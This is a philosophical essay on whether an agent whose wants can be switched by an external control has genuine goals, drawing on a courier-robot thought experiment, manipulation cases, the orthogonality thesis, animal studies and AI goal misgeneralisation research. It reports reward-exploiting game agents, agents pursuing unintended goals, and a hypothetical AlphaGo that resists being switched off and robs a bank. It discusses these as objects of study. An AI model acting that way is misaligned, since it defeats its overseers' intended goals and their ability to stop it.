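# Whether an agent whose desires can be changed at will has genuine goals

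## What is the question about agents whose wants can be switched?

A switchable agent is an agent with an external control that determines what it wants. Philosophers mostly discuss them in thought experiments where scientists adjust somebody's brain, and engineers work with them as software whose objective a programmer can replace. The question is whether such an agent has goals in the way a thirsty person has the goal of getting a drink, or whether talk of its goals is only a loose way of describing what the control makes it do. The philosophy of desire, the debate about free will and manipulation, and research on artificial intelligence (AI) all bear on the answer.

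Suppose a courier robot loads parcels at a depot each morning and carries them to the addresses on their labels. When roadworks close a street, it finds a detour. When nobody answers the door, it tries the neighbour and comes back in the afternoon. A dial on its back has pointed to "deliver" since the robot left the factory. If somebody turned the dial to "recycle", the robot would want to recycle the parcels instead, and it would be just as good at finding a way around the same roadworks to the recycling plant.

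A second robot could be built to the same plans but without the dial. Some people will doubt that any robot wants anything, for reasons unrelated to the dial. But if the robot without a dial does have goals, would adding a dial take them away?

### Goals, competence and the dial

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent wants and steers towards. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a desired state of the world or a set of such states, so many different outcomes can satisfy one goal. The courier's parcel, for example, can arrive at ten or at eleven, in the addressee's hands or her neighbour's. Philosophers tend to say "desire" where engineers say "goal", and for the courier the two words mean the same thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), most theories also treat desires as being for states of affairs, even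 when ordinary speech names an object. Someone who wants tea wants to drink some, probably soon, and owning an untouched cup of it would not satisfy her. Similarly, whether the courier gets what it wants by leaving a parcel in the rain outside the right house depends on which state of affairs it wants.

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants as a means to another goal. The courier, for instance, wants to reach the bridge only because it is on the way to Mill Lane. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. For the courier, that is presumably the parcels' arrival, though one of the worries below puts even this in doubt. An agent can want the same thing in both ways at once. For example, a father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

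An agent's competence is its ability to bring about an outcome if it pursues it, and its motivation is what it actually uses that competence to bring about. The courier with its dial at "deliver" can lift parcels, read a map and find the recycling plant, which is nearly everything it would need for recycling, but it doesn't go there. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, on how AI systems that plan ahead might come to want things, uses "desires" for whatever leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when both are viable options. On that usage, the dial changes the robot's desires but not its abilities. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, relies on the same distinction when he defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He describes a system's goals, roughly,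 as the things that motivate its behaviour or the states it wants to achieve.

The dial is an external control, meaning anything outside the agent's own deliberation that sets its wants. It might be a written instruction to a language model, an edit to the model's internal network, or an electrode in a brain. Surgeons already implant electrodes for deep brain stimulation, a treatment that passes current through selected brain regions. In *Agency and intervention*, Roskies (2015) discusses the questions such interventions raise about agency.

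Chin and colleagues separate the entity that sets a goal from the system that achieves it. On their account, a thermostat is purely a system. A person chooses the temperature, and the thermostat maintains it without setting any goals of its own. Their other example is a delivery company that chooses a driver's route and schedule. The driver is also an entity, with his own goals of driving the truck and handing over the right parcels. So an agent can take its task from somebody else and still have goals. The courier has a dial like the thermostat, which suggests that it has no goals of its own, but it behaves on the road like the driver, which suggests that it does.

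### The sceptical argument

Someone who thinks the dial settles the matter can argue like this:

1. A genuine goal explains what the agent does.
2. If a dial can set an agent's want to anything at all, the dial explains what the agent does.
3. If the dial explains what the agent does, the want does not.
4. So the want is not a genuine goal.

The opening premise has respectable support. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account on which a state is a desire because it works with belief to produce action, and no particular feeling is required. The most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey similarly holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. If that is right, it would be odd to believe in a desire that did nothing to explain behaviour. Some rival theories tie desire to pleasure or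 learning and treat its link with action as less essential, so not everyone accepts the premise. Still, most people who say that the courier took the back road because it wanted to reach Mill Lane are offering the want as an explanation.

The claim about the dial rests on a simple experiment. If the robot, the streets and the parcels stay the same and someone turns the dial, the robot goes somewhere else. Dung gives a case from actual AI systems. In standard reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. Programs trained to play video games sometimes find an exploit that earns reward without playing the game as intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely. An engineer asked why the program is circling will probably point to the scoring rule. Dung thinks the reward function determines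 the system's final goal, in a thin sense of "goal" where attributing a goal to a system characterises a pattern in its behaviour. The sceptic accepts the same facts but concludes that the goal adds nothing to the explanation the rule already provides.

That conclusion needs the premise, easily left unstated, that if the dial explains what the agent does, the want doesn't. This sounds right for a thermostat. The office is at 20 degrees because the caretaker set it to 20, and we don't need to add that the thermostat wanted it that way. The premise is much less plausible for a person who has eaten a bag of salted crisps. The crisps explain why she went to the kitchen for water, and so does her thirst, because the crisps worked by making her thirsty. Much of the disagreement about switchable agents is over whether the dial is more like the thermostat setting or the crisps.

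### Four worries inside the argument

People who find the argument persuasive may mean different things by it, and an answer to one version may not answer the others.

One worry is that the goal is too unstable to count. Suppose children get hold of the courier and turn the dial every half minute. It sets off for Mill Lane, turns towards the recycling plant, turns back, and by evening has done neither job. But a desire can be brief and still be real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples include a woman who wants a cup of tea now and a man whose desire for new skates lasts two or three months, and her desire is as real as his. If the courier in the children's hands never wanted to do either job, it must be because no want lasted long enough to organise what the robot did.

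A different worry is that someone could remove the goal at any moment, even if no one ever turns the dial. The courier delivers parcels for ten years, but on any day anyone who reached its back could have turned it into a recycler, so its devotion to delivery can seem not to be its own. The philosopher Derk Pereboom's much-discussed case of Plum has this feature. In a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a team of neuroscientists can manipulate Plum's neural states at any time by a radio-like technology, and they press a button just before he begins to reason about his situation. The neuroscientists both have a power over Plum and use it. If something seems wrong with Plum's agency, it matters whether the power or its use is responsible, because the courier that nobody touches is subject only to the power.

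Another worry is that the goal is someone else's. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, retells the philosopher Alfred Mele's story about Beth, an exceptionally sweet person who worked for years to become one. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who enjoyed torturing animals as a boy and trained himself to do it without guilt or misgiving. Beth wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds it entirely consistent with her new values, and she acts on it. Many people think that Beth does not act freely. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, identify a family of views on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects freedom and responsibility in such cases. The doubt is about whether the desire is Beth's own, since the story assumes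 that she has it. So a "genuine" want can mean one that really exists or one that really belongs to the agent who has it, and the sceptical argument easily shifts between these meanings.

The remaining worry is that the courier's only real goal has always been to obey the dial. On this view, it doesn't want parcels delivered for their own sake, just as a soldier ordered to climb a hill need not want the hill. Its desire to deliver them would be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a realizer desire, which is a desire for something that counts as an instance of what one wants for its own sake. This differs slightly from an instrumental desire. If someone wants to be civil and therefore wants not to shout at a noisy passer-by, keeping quiet is a way of being civil rather than a means to it. Likewise, delivering parcels while the dial points to "deliver" would be a way of obeying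 the dial. If this worry is correct, the robot still has a genuine goal, but observers have misidentified it.

Either of these worries can arise without the other. Suppose the owner sets the dial once and then welds it in place. Nobody can now remove the goal, but somebody else still chose it. Or suppose the agent controls the dial. Cyr discusses Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", in which Mark, whose brain damage has left him unable to enjoy anything, receives a neural prosthesis modelled on the brains of four thousand dead men. At first he likes everything, including both good and bad music. His doctor then gives him software with an imaginary slider for setting how much pleasure he takes in each thing, and he uses it to crave nothing more toxic than fruit. He also arranges to fall in love with a woman who walks into the bookshop where he works. Mark's tastes are easily removed,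 but he sets them himself. Whether his slider is an external control is debatable, since his own deliberation moves it. He still worries that his choice of the woman was artificial, and she leaves him when she learns the whole story.

### Three meanings of "modifiable"

To call an agent's wants modifiable can mean that someone could change them, that someone once did, or that someone keeps changing them.

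The courier whose dial has never moved is modifiable only because someone could turn it. Beth's wants were changed once, by psychologists who have finished their work by the time she wakes, and the example works even if they never return. The courier would be like Beth in this respect if it had spent its first week as a recycler before the owner turned the dial to "deliver" and threw away the key. The courier in the children's hands is modifiable in the strongest sense, since its wants change all day.

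The worry about instability applies only if someone keeps changing the want. The worry about removal applies even if the want never changes, as long as the dial works. A single past intervention is enough to raise the worry that the want is someone else's. Obedience to the dial may be hard to detect until the dial moves, because a robot that wants to deliver and a robot that wants to obey a dial set to "deliver" can behave the same way all day.

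In a looser sense, the robot's want can be changed if an engineer could have built it to want something different. The online discussion of *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post about artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can), distinguishes being able to build a system that optimises for any goal from building a single system that can switch between arbitrary goals while it is running. The builders of the robot without a dial could have chosen a different goal for it, and the same is true of every machine that has a goal. If that freedom at the design stage were enough to make a goal fake, the dial would be irrelevant. The sceptical argument is most distinctive when applied to the running system, whose want can change while its map, its motors and its memory of the morning's round stay the same.

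### What depends on the answer

The most practical reason to care about the question is prediction. Someone who knows that the courier wants the parcels delivered can predict that it will find a way round unfamiliar roadworks, without knowing anything about its wiring. Someone who thinks it wants to obey the dial will expect the same detour, but might expect different behaviour when the dial sticks or a stranger reaches for it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that knowing whether an AI system pursues goals, and which ones, is foundational for explaining, predicting and governing it. It also argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems grow more capable, because behaving well may also serve bad goals. However, prediction may not require much of a goal. The post *Ability to solve long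 horizon tasks correlates with wanting* ascribes wants "in the behaviorist sense" to a system that keeps turning back towards a target whatever gets in its way, without making any claim about what goes on inside it.

Responsibility seems to require more. Suppose a box of medicine goes to the recycling plant because a passer-by turned the dial. It would be natural to blame the passer-by rather than the robot. Blame is harder to assign when the agent is a person. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, which Cyr defends, a person acts freely if, when she acts, she wants to do the thing and also wants that desire to be the one that moves her. Beth passes this test on the morning of the murder. Mele concludes that freedom depends partly on an agent's history. Cyr replies that nobody chose the character she started life with, so having no control over the source of one's character can't by itself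 rule out freedom.

Whether an agent's desires are genuine may also matter for its own interests. On some views of well-being, a life goes better when its owner's desires are satisfied, so an agent with genuine desires has something to lose. Here, whether the courier feels anything may matter more than whether its desires are as secure as those of a twin without a dial. Chin and colleagues say that a corporation "wants" profit without supposing that it is conscious, and they treat AI systems the same way if their behaviour is goal-directed enough. The philosopher Galen Strawson, by contrast, holds that nothing can be a desire without consciousness. If he is right, an unfeeling courier has no desires to frustrate, with or without a dial. If he is wrong, or if the courier does feel something, turning the dial may affect its well-being. When the dial is turned halfway through the morning's round,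 the robot stops wanting the remaining parcels delivered and wants them pulped instead. The new desire can be satisfied completely, but it is unclear whether that makes up for the old one.

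## Can an agent be good at pursuing something it does not want?

People often have abilities they don't want to use. A vegetarian chef may know how to roast a duck, and a reformed burglar can still open a locked window. Likewise, the courier robot with its dial at "deliver" is able to recycle but doesn't want to. If abilities never depend on what an agent wants, turning the dial would change the robot's goal without affecting its skill. But some skills might exist only in agents that want particular things. In that case, turning the dial could make the robot worse at finding its way around, and some settings might not be possible at all.

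### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known statement of the separation between intelligence and goals is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. According to the thesis, agents could occupy more or less any point on the graph. His examples include a machine whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist.

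Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An objector who says that a truly intelligent machine would see that paperclips are pointless is using the word for something richer, such as good judgement about what is worth doing. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show the difference. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would rather face agony next Tuesday than a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, and would presumably be good at arranging to have all his dental work done on Tuesdays.

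Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is consistent with David Hume's view that belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every fact about what is good without acquiring a new final goal. But Bostrom doesn't think the thesis depends on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, for instance, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them.

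The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, and he defends a narrower version. More important for the courier robot, Bostrom also suggests that perhaps an agent has motivations only if they help determine its decisions. The dial can give the robot a desire to recycle because the dial is connected to whatever chooses its routes, whereas a note reading "recycle" taped to its back is not.

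Armstrong says explicitly that he is describing which agents could exist and is not trying to show that goals can vary freely over time. A switchable agent has the harder task of keeping its skill while its goal changes.

### The payment argument

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, argues that skills and goals combine freely by considering what people can do for money. If aliens credibly offered you a million dollars for every paperclip you made, you could estimate how many paperclips a given plan would produce and look for a plan that produces a lot of them. Buying a wire factory would probably beat bending the paperclips by hand. The money is your reason for asking these questions, but it doesn't affect the answers, which are about wire and machines. So an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions and reach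 the same answers without being paid.

Arbital's weak conclusion is that some possible agent makes paperclips because it wants them. Its strong conclusion is that this agent needn't be twisted or unusually complicated, because wanting paperclips adds no difficulty to making them. Neither covers goals that nobody could pursue for any fee, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

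Armstrong's version uses a threat instead of money. Someone with a gun to their head may put great effort into filling in forms or walking a stranger's dog, and the gun has not made them any more or less intelligent. People with jobs do similar things for a salary. A hostage who drives a getaway car well is therefore good at pursuing something he wants only as a means to staying alive. The payment argument needs a further step to show that what is true of an agent pursuing an outcome as a means is also true of one pursuing it as an end.

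This step is open to doubt because people who take the aliens' money keep their ordinary human motives while they work. One of them might read about metallurgy out of curiosity and discover a better way to make wire, which an agent that cared only about paperclips would have missed. Arbital's answer is that if you can see that research would lead to more paperclips, so can the agent, and it will do the research for that reason. This is convincing when the benefits are foreseeable, but less so when nobody could have known what the research would turn up. Even then, an agent that noticed how often open-ended research leads to useful discoveries could do it as a matter of policy.

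Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt in the comments on the entry. He thought 99 per cent confidence in the thesis was far too high, at least if the thesis means that an agent could pursue any goal with full efficiency. According to Arbital, he sees a significant probability that only some goals would remain stable in powerful AI systems with realistic computing resources. For example, an agent might reliably keep goals about its own sensory input, because training can check those directly, but not goals about the outside world. The payment argument doesn't rule this out. It shows that a person can work out how to make paperclips without loving them, which makes it plausible, though not certain, that something else could love them and be just as competent.

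The same is true within a single agent whose goal is set by a dial. Suppose one part of the courier robot predicts where each route leads and what will happen to the parcels, and another part scores the predicted outcomes. A route to Mill Lane scores highly when the dial is set to "deliver", while a route to the plant scores highest when it is set to "recycle". Turning the dial changes the scores but not the predictions, because the bridge is closed whatever the robot wants. Armstrong describes something similar when he discusses oracles, AI systems that accurately answer questions about the consequences of actions. If someone could build an oracle, a less capable agent with almost any goal could ask it which action would serve that goal best, because the accuracy of the answers would not depend on the agent's aims.

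However, the courier's predictions and scores are separate because the example defines them that way. Armstrong points out that the thesis would be trivially true of a program with an explicit utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number), since a programmer could replace the rule, but that neural networks and people don't work like this. In a person, abilities and motives develop together, and we need evidence from real agents to tell how cleanly they can be separated.

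### Would an intelligent agent reconsider its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. They object to extending it to general intelligence of the human kind, which can also question whether its goal is any good. For example, someone playing chess with a small child can see that winning isn't the point and let the child win. Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out which objectives matter and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

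Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Believers in the orthogonality thesis readily suppose that it might realise it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it might plan to rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Yet they assume it will never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts but rule out the third.

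Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider such a thought, but would judge it by the goal it already has. If a paperclip maximiser wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals. The standard it has is the number of paperclips, and caring about ecosystems would usually lead to fewer. He allows for odd exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it meets unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promise to look after a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then ensure the most paperclips by giving up its goal. Dung similarly distinguishes being able to revise a final goal from having a motive to revise it.

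But people do seem to revise their final goals. Dung suggests that their truly final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise, though hunger strikers are at least a difficult case for this view. He also suggests that humans and machines may differ. Häggström considers what it would mean if a paperclip maximiser did abandon paperclips for something worthier. He answers that its goal was never simply paperclips, and was more like "make paperclips until something worthier turns up". This protects his claim, but if every change of goal proves that the agent had a more complicated goal all along, no behaviour could count as evidence that intelligent agents abandon their goals. Arbital, by contrast, presents the orthogonality thesis as a claim that evidence could refute.

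Even if Müller and Cannon are right, being able to pursue a goal is still different from wanting it. A courier that thought about recycling and decided it was pointless would still know the way to the recycling plant. Their objection matters more for how long a reflective agent would keep a bizarre goal, and so for whether every goal it could be given would last.

### Do some abilities depend on particular goals?

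The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, suggests that learning moral values and learning to respond well to the rest of the world may depend on each other. He points to evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, a highly intelligent artificial system might be unable to stop responding to moral considerations without serious damage to its other abilities. A dial that made the courier stop caring about pedestrians might then also make it worse at predicting what they will do.

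Dung replies that understanding morality doesn't entail caring about it. A superintelligent machine could write the best ethics papers and have no motive to act on them. Some people may already be amoralists, who can give excellent moral advice but feel no pull to follow it. Strong internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be motivated to do it, so they would deny that the amoralist's judgements are genuine. But as Dung points out, that is a view about what to call a moral judgement. A machine that says killing is wrong while it turns people into paperclips would fail the internalist's test for sincerity, but it would be no less competent or dangerous.

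This is a good answer if Railton's point is about moral understanding. It is less satisfying if being "responsive" to other people's suffering includes being moved by it, because Railton would then be suggesting that caring helped produce the understanding. Dung recognises that a successful objection would have to show that certain final goals are necessary for having or learning certain abilities. He notes that engineers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to do well by more or less any reward function, as long as the rewards aren't too rare. He leaves open whether a wide variety of reward functions could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

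An agent might need a certain goal to learn a skill but not to keep it. Someone who learns Portuguese because she loves a man from Porto doesn't forget it when she falls out of love. Likewise, the courier might have had to want deliveries while it was learning the city, and somebody could have fitted the dial afterwards. If some skills work this way, an agent couldn't learn them with just any goal, but it might still keep them if someone changed its goals later.

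Current AI systems can make Railton's picture look more plausible than it is. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to expensive safety training and say that capable models without it don't show the same agreement. Their own nine studies, with 3,895 participants, examined people's beliefs and found that people tended to infer both moral competence and moral motivation from a machine's intelligence. In some of the studies, participants rated an AI system comparable to current models, then rated it as more moral after reading about a breakthrough that rapidly increased its intelligence. So people commonly feel that a cleverer machine must have better goals, but this feeling is poor evidence about the machine.

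### Rats and mice

In 1930 the psychologists Tolman and Honzik published an experiment on rats that knew more than their behavior showed. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* charts the results for three groups of hungry rats over 22 days. Each rat had one trial a day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. The first group always found food at the end of the maze, the second never did, and the third found none until day 11.

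The first group, which found food every day, made steadily fewer errors, while the second kept wandering. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* reports that the third group's errors fell sharply on day 12, and from then on these rats did as well as the first group. A single meal could hardly have taught them the whole maze. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had already learned the layout but didn't use the knowledge until they had a reason to.

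The experiment is good evidence that a rat can know a route without running it. The rats' final goal may not have changed, though. They were hungry from the start, so they presumably wanted food all along, and finding it on day 11 gave them a new instrumental goal of reaching the end of the maze. They may also have had a motive for learning the maze before then. Even the rats that never found food improved somewhat, perhaps because they were curious or wanted to get out.

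Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, changed the state of rats' bodies without giving them new information. Each time they briefly inserted a metal lever near a rat, the rat then experienced an unpleasant taste as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to be repelled by the lever. They then depleted the rats' sodium, which created an appetite for salt. The next time the rats saw the lever, they jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had only ever found such intense saltiness disgusting.

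Salt suits this kind of test because, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains, laboratory animals eat plenty of it and almost never experience a deficiency. The rats couldn't have learned from an earlier shortage that salt would help. Their knowledge of what the lever predicted hadn't changed, but the lever now attracted them instead of repelling them. This is closer to changing a desire directly than anything in the maze experiment.

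Salt appetite may be unusual in being reversible, though. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a 2019 study, found that salt normally made rats lick less and reduced the activity of their dopamine neurons. After sodium depletion, the rats licked vigorously, and those neurons responded even more strongly than they had to sugar. As far as the researchers know, this reversal between punishment and reward is unique to salt. Rats may have evolved it without their other appetites becoming reversible.

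It is also not certain what the switch controlled. Neuroscientists put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean the pull of a cue rather than a considered desire for an outcome. The lever was only a signal, so gnawing it did not produce salt. The rats' behaviour shows that the lever attracted them, but not that they were following a plan to get salt.

Other researchers have used light to make mice eat, as Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson did in 2011. Their technique, optogenetics, involved genetically modifying AgRP neurons to respond to light. These neurons lie in the hypothalamus and become more active when an animal goes without food. According to *Plasticity of the Melanocortin System*, a review of the research, activating them artificially is enough to make mice feed voraciously within a short time. It also makes them look for food, as *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained,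 positive reinforcement signal* reports, whereas inhibiting the neurons stops mice eating. The mice already know how to find and chew food, and the light makes them use those skills without giving them any information about where food is.

One reason to think the mouse really wants to eat is that the light acts on neurons also involved in ordinary hunger. *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* describes how these neurons, called AgRP neurons, respond to the body's own signals, including leptin, a hormone from fat cells that reduces food-seeking. So the light is more like a bag of crisps that makes someone thirsty than like the setting on a thermostat. Another reason is that the mouse goes looking for food, which is hard to dismiss as a jaw reflex.

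The activity of these neurons is not the same as the desire to eat, however. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* notes that when a hungry animal sees or smells food, the neurons quieten within seconds, often before the first bite, and stay quiet through the meal, yet the animal keeps eating. The researchers hypothesize that the neurons send a long-lasting signal that continues to drive feeding after they fall silent. If that is right, stimulating the neurons starts a state in the mouse that outlasts the stimulation, so the stimulation and the desire to eat are different things. This doesn't establish whether a mouse feels hungry under the lamp in the way it does after a day without food.

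### Machines with the wrong goal

The machine evidence comes from small game-playing networks of the early 2020s, which are simpler than current systems but easier to experiment on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dealt with the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

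They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal there. To state the idea precisely, they compare two explanations of a trajectory, τ, which is a record of what the agent did. One explanation treats it as an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other treats it as a device d that follows a fixed policy:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

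For each possible reward function, the first formula takes the probability of the trajectory if the agent were pursuing that function and weights it by η, the function's prior plausibility. The second formula does the same for devices. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment but the first formula gives, on average, a larger value than the second. The behaviour then looks like the pursuit of a goal, although not the one the engineers intended.

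On any morning when nobody touched the dial, the courier and its twin without a dial would produce the same trajectories, so this test would give them the same result. If a robot has a goal whenever that goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed policy does, an unused dial is irrelevant. Whether that is enough to have a goal is a question for theories of desire.

In CoinRun, the researchers changed the environment between training and testing, not the agent's goal, so it isn't quite a case of switching. The change separated two outcomes that had always occurred together, and the agent turned out to be pursuing the one they hadn't intended. Langosco and colleagues also found that agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. The agents could all cope with the obstacles but differed in where they went, as one would expect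 if skill and goals can vary separately.

Even here, competence isn't perfectly separate from goals. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent might not recognise the coin in a new place. If so, the agent failed partly through lack of competence, because it couldn't have been good at pursuing something it couldn't identify. The agent's goal can also be hard to pin down. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line lay on the only path to the gem. But nothing in its training had required it to prefer colour to shape, and it isn't obvious that before the test it already wanted "something yellow" rather than "that yellow line".

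In a third game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one made sense. When Langosco and colleagues provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It looks as if the agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake, though in training they were useful only as a means to open chests.

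*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and distinguishes ability from goals in a way that applies to agents whose desires can be switched. It defines a model's goals as the capabilities the model exhibits without any tuning. A capability that appears only after an engineer adjusts the model is therefore something the model can do but is not yet trying to do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that if an agent plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding, a better understanding of the world may only help it plan more competently for the wrong outcome.

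*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports something closer to direct control over what an agent pursues. The researchers studied a network that made its way through mazes to a piece of cheese, and identified 11 internal channels that seemed to track where the cheese was. By editing the activity in these channels while the network ran, they could steer it towards squares they had chosen. They measured success by the normalised probability that the network would follow the path to the chosen square, averaged over all the squares it could legally occupy in 13 × 13 mazes. This was 0.647 when they edited a single channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

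Moving the actual cheese redirected the network more effectively than the edits did, which suggests that the edits missed other parts of the network that also helped steer it toward the cheese. The network could still find its way through a maze after an edit, as one would expect if its skill and its target are separable. But it isn't clear that this target was a desire. The edited channels tracked the location of the cheese, so the researchers may have made the network behave as if the cheese were somewhere else, much as a decoy changes where a duck expects to find company without changing its desire for company.

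## What do theories of desire say about a switchable agent?

Suppose somebody turns the courier robot's dial from "deliver" to "recycle" while it is carrying parcels, and it heads for the recycling plant. Its behaviour has clearly changed, but philosophers disagree about what else must be true for the robot to want the parcels recycled. On some theories, it has the new desire as soon as the dial moves, while on others that depends on what the dial is connected to or on the robot's history.

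### Dispositions to act

On the simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, an organism desires whatever it is disposed to bring about by acting. This is too broad, because a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a more careful version from Robert Stalnaker (1984), who defines desire and belief together. An agent desires that P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P true if its beliefs were true. It believes that P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if P and its other beliefs were true.

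A single movement can't settle what the robot wants, because each half of the definition mentions the other. If the robot turns left at the bridge, it may want to recycle the parcels and believe that the plant is on the left, or it may want to deliver them and believe that Mill Lane is on the left. Which of these is true depends on its other dispositions. After passing a sign saying that the plant has moved to the harbour, a robot that wanted to recycle the parcels would head there, but one that was lost on the way to Mill Lane would ignore the sign.

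By this test, the courier wants the parcels recycled as soon as the dial moves, because it would already take whatever route it believed led to the plant, even though it has never recycled anything. The label on the dial may describe the desire only roughly. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) point out in *Getting What You Want* that someone can want to drink milk without having a desire that spoiled milk would satisfy. Similarly, the courier might be disposed to take parcels to the plant but not to tear them up in the road for the street sweepers.

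A well-known objection is that someone can have the disposition without the desire. Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off. In Graham Oddie's version, which Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes, a demon plants a chip in the brain of a man called Radioman. Whenever Radioman believes he can turn on a radio within reach, he does. He dislikes the noise and would be just as happy if radios didn't exist. The chip seems similar to the courier's dial. If Radioman doesn't want the radios on, perhaps the courier doesn't want the parcels recycled.

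Atheist Ethicist replies on Stalnaker's behalf that Radioman isn't really acting. His arm goes out much as his heart beats, and he isn't looking for means to an end. The courier, by contrast, looks for another road when the first is closed. But a demon could make a better chip, one that led Radioman to buy batteries and plan his evenings around the opening hours of electrical shops, still without seeing any point in turning radios on. Anyone who thinks that even this Radioman doesn't want the radios on must believe that desire requires more than purposeful action.

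The missing ingredient may be what Chris Heathwood calls genuine attraction. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, he distinguishes it from wanting in the behavioural sense, which is a mere disposition to try to get something. Oddie holds that what we desire appears good to us. Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 07* (2018) describes Oddie's companion case of Radiowoman, whose chip makes a playing radio seem good to her, so she feels drawn to it and satisfied when it comes on. She has the desire even though a demon caused it. So on Oddie's view an implanted device can produce a real desire, provided that it changes how things seem to the agent. If nothing seems good or bad to the courier, then on this view it never wanted to deliver parcels and doesn't now want to recycle them.

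### Interpretation and the thermostat

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them makes good sense of its behaviour. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how to ascribe them. The interpreter treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and then what it ought to want. The interpreter then predicts that the system will do whatever would further those wants if its beliefs were true. Dennett counts a system as a true believer if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and in quantity.

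An onlooker who sees the dial move can immediately use this method to predict what the robot courier will do. If the robot knows about the roadworks and wants the parcels recycled, it will probably take the ring road to the recycling plant. Dennett adds that ascribing a bizarre desire requires a special story about how the system came to have it. Wanting to recycle customers' parcels is a bizarre desire for a delivery robot, and the turn of the dial explains how the robot came to have it.

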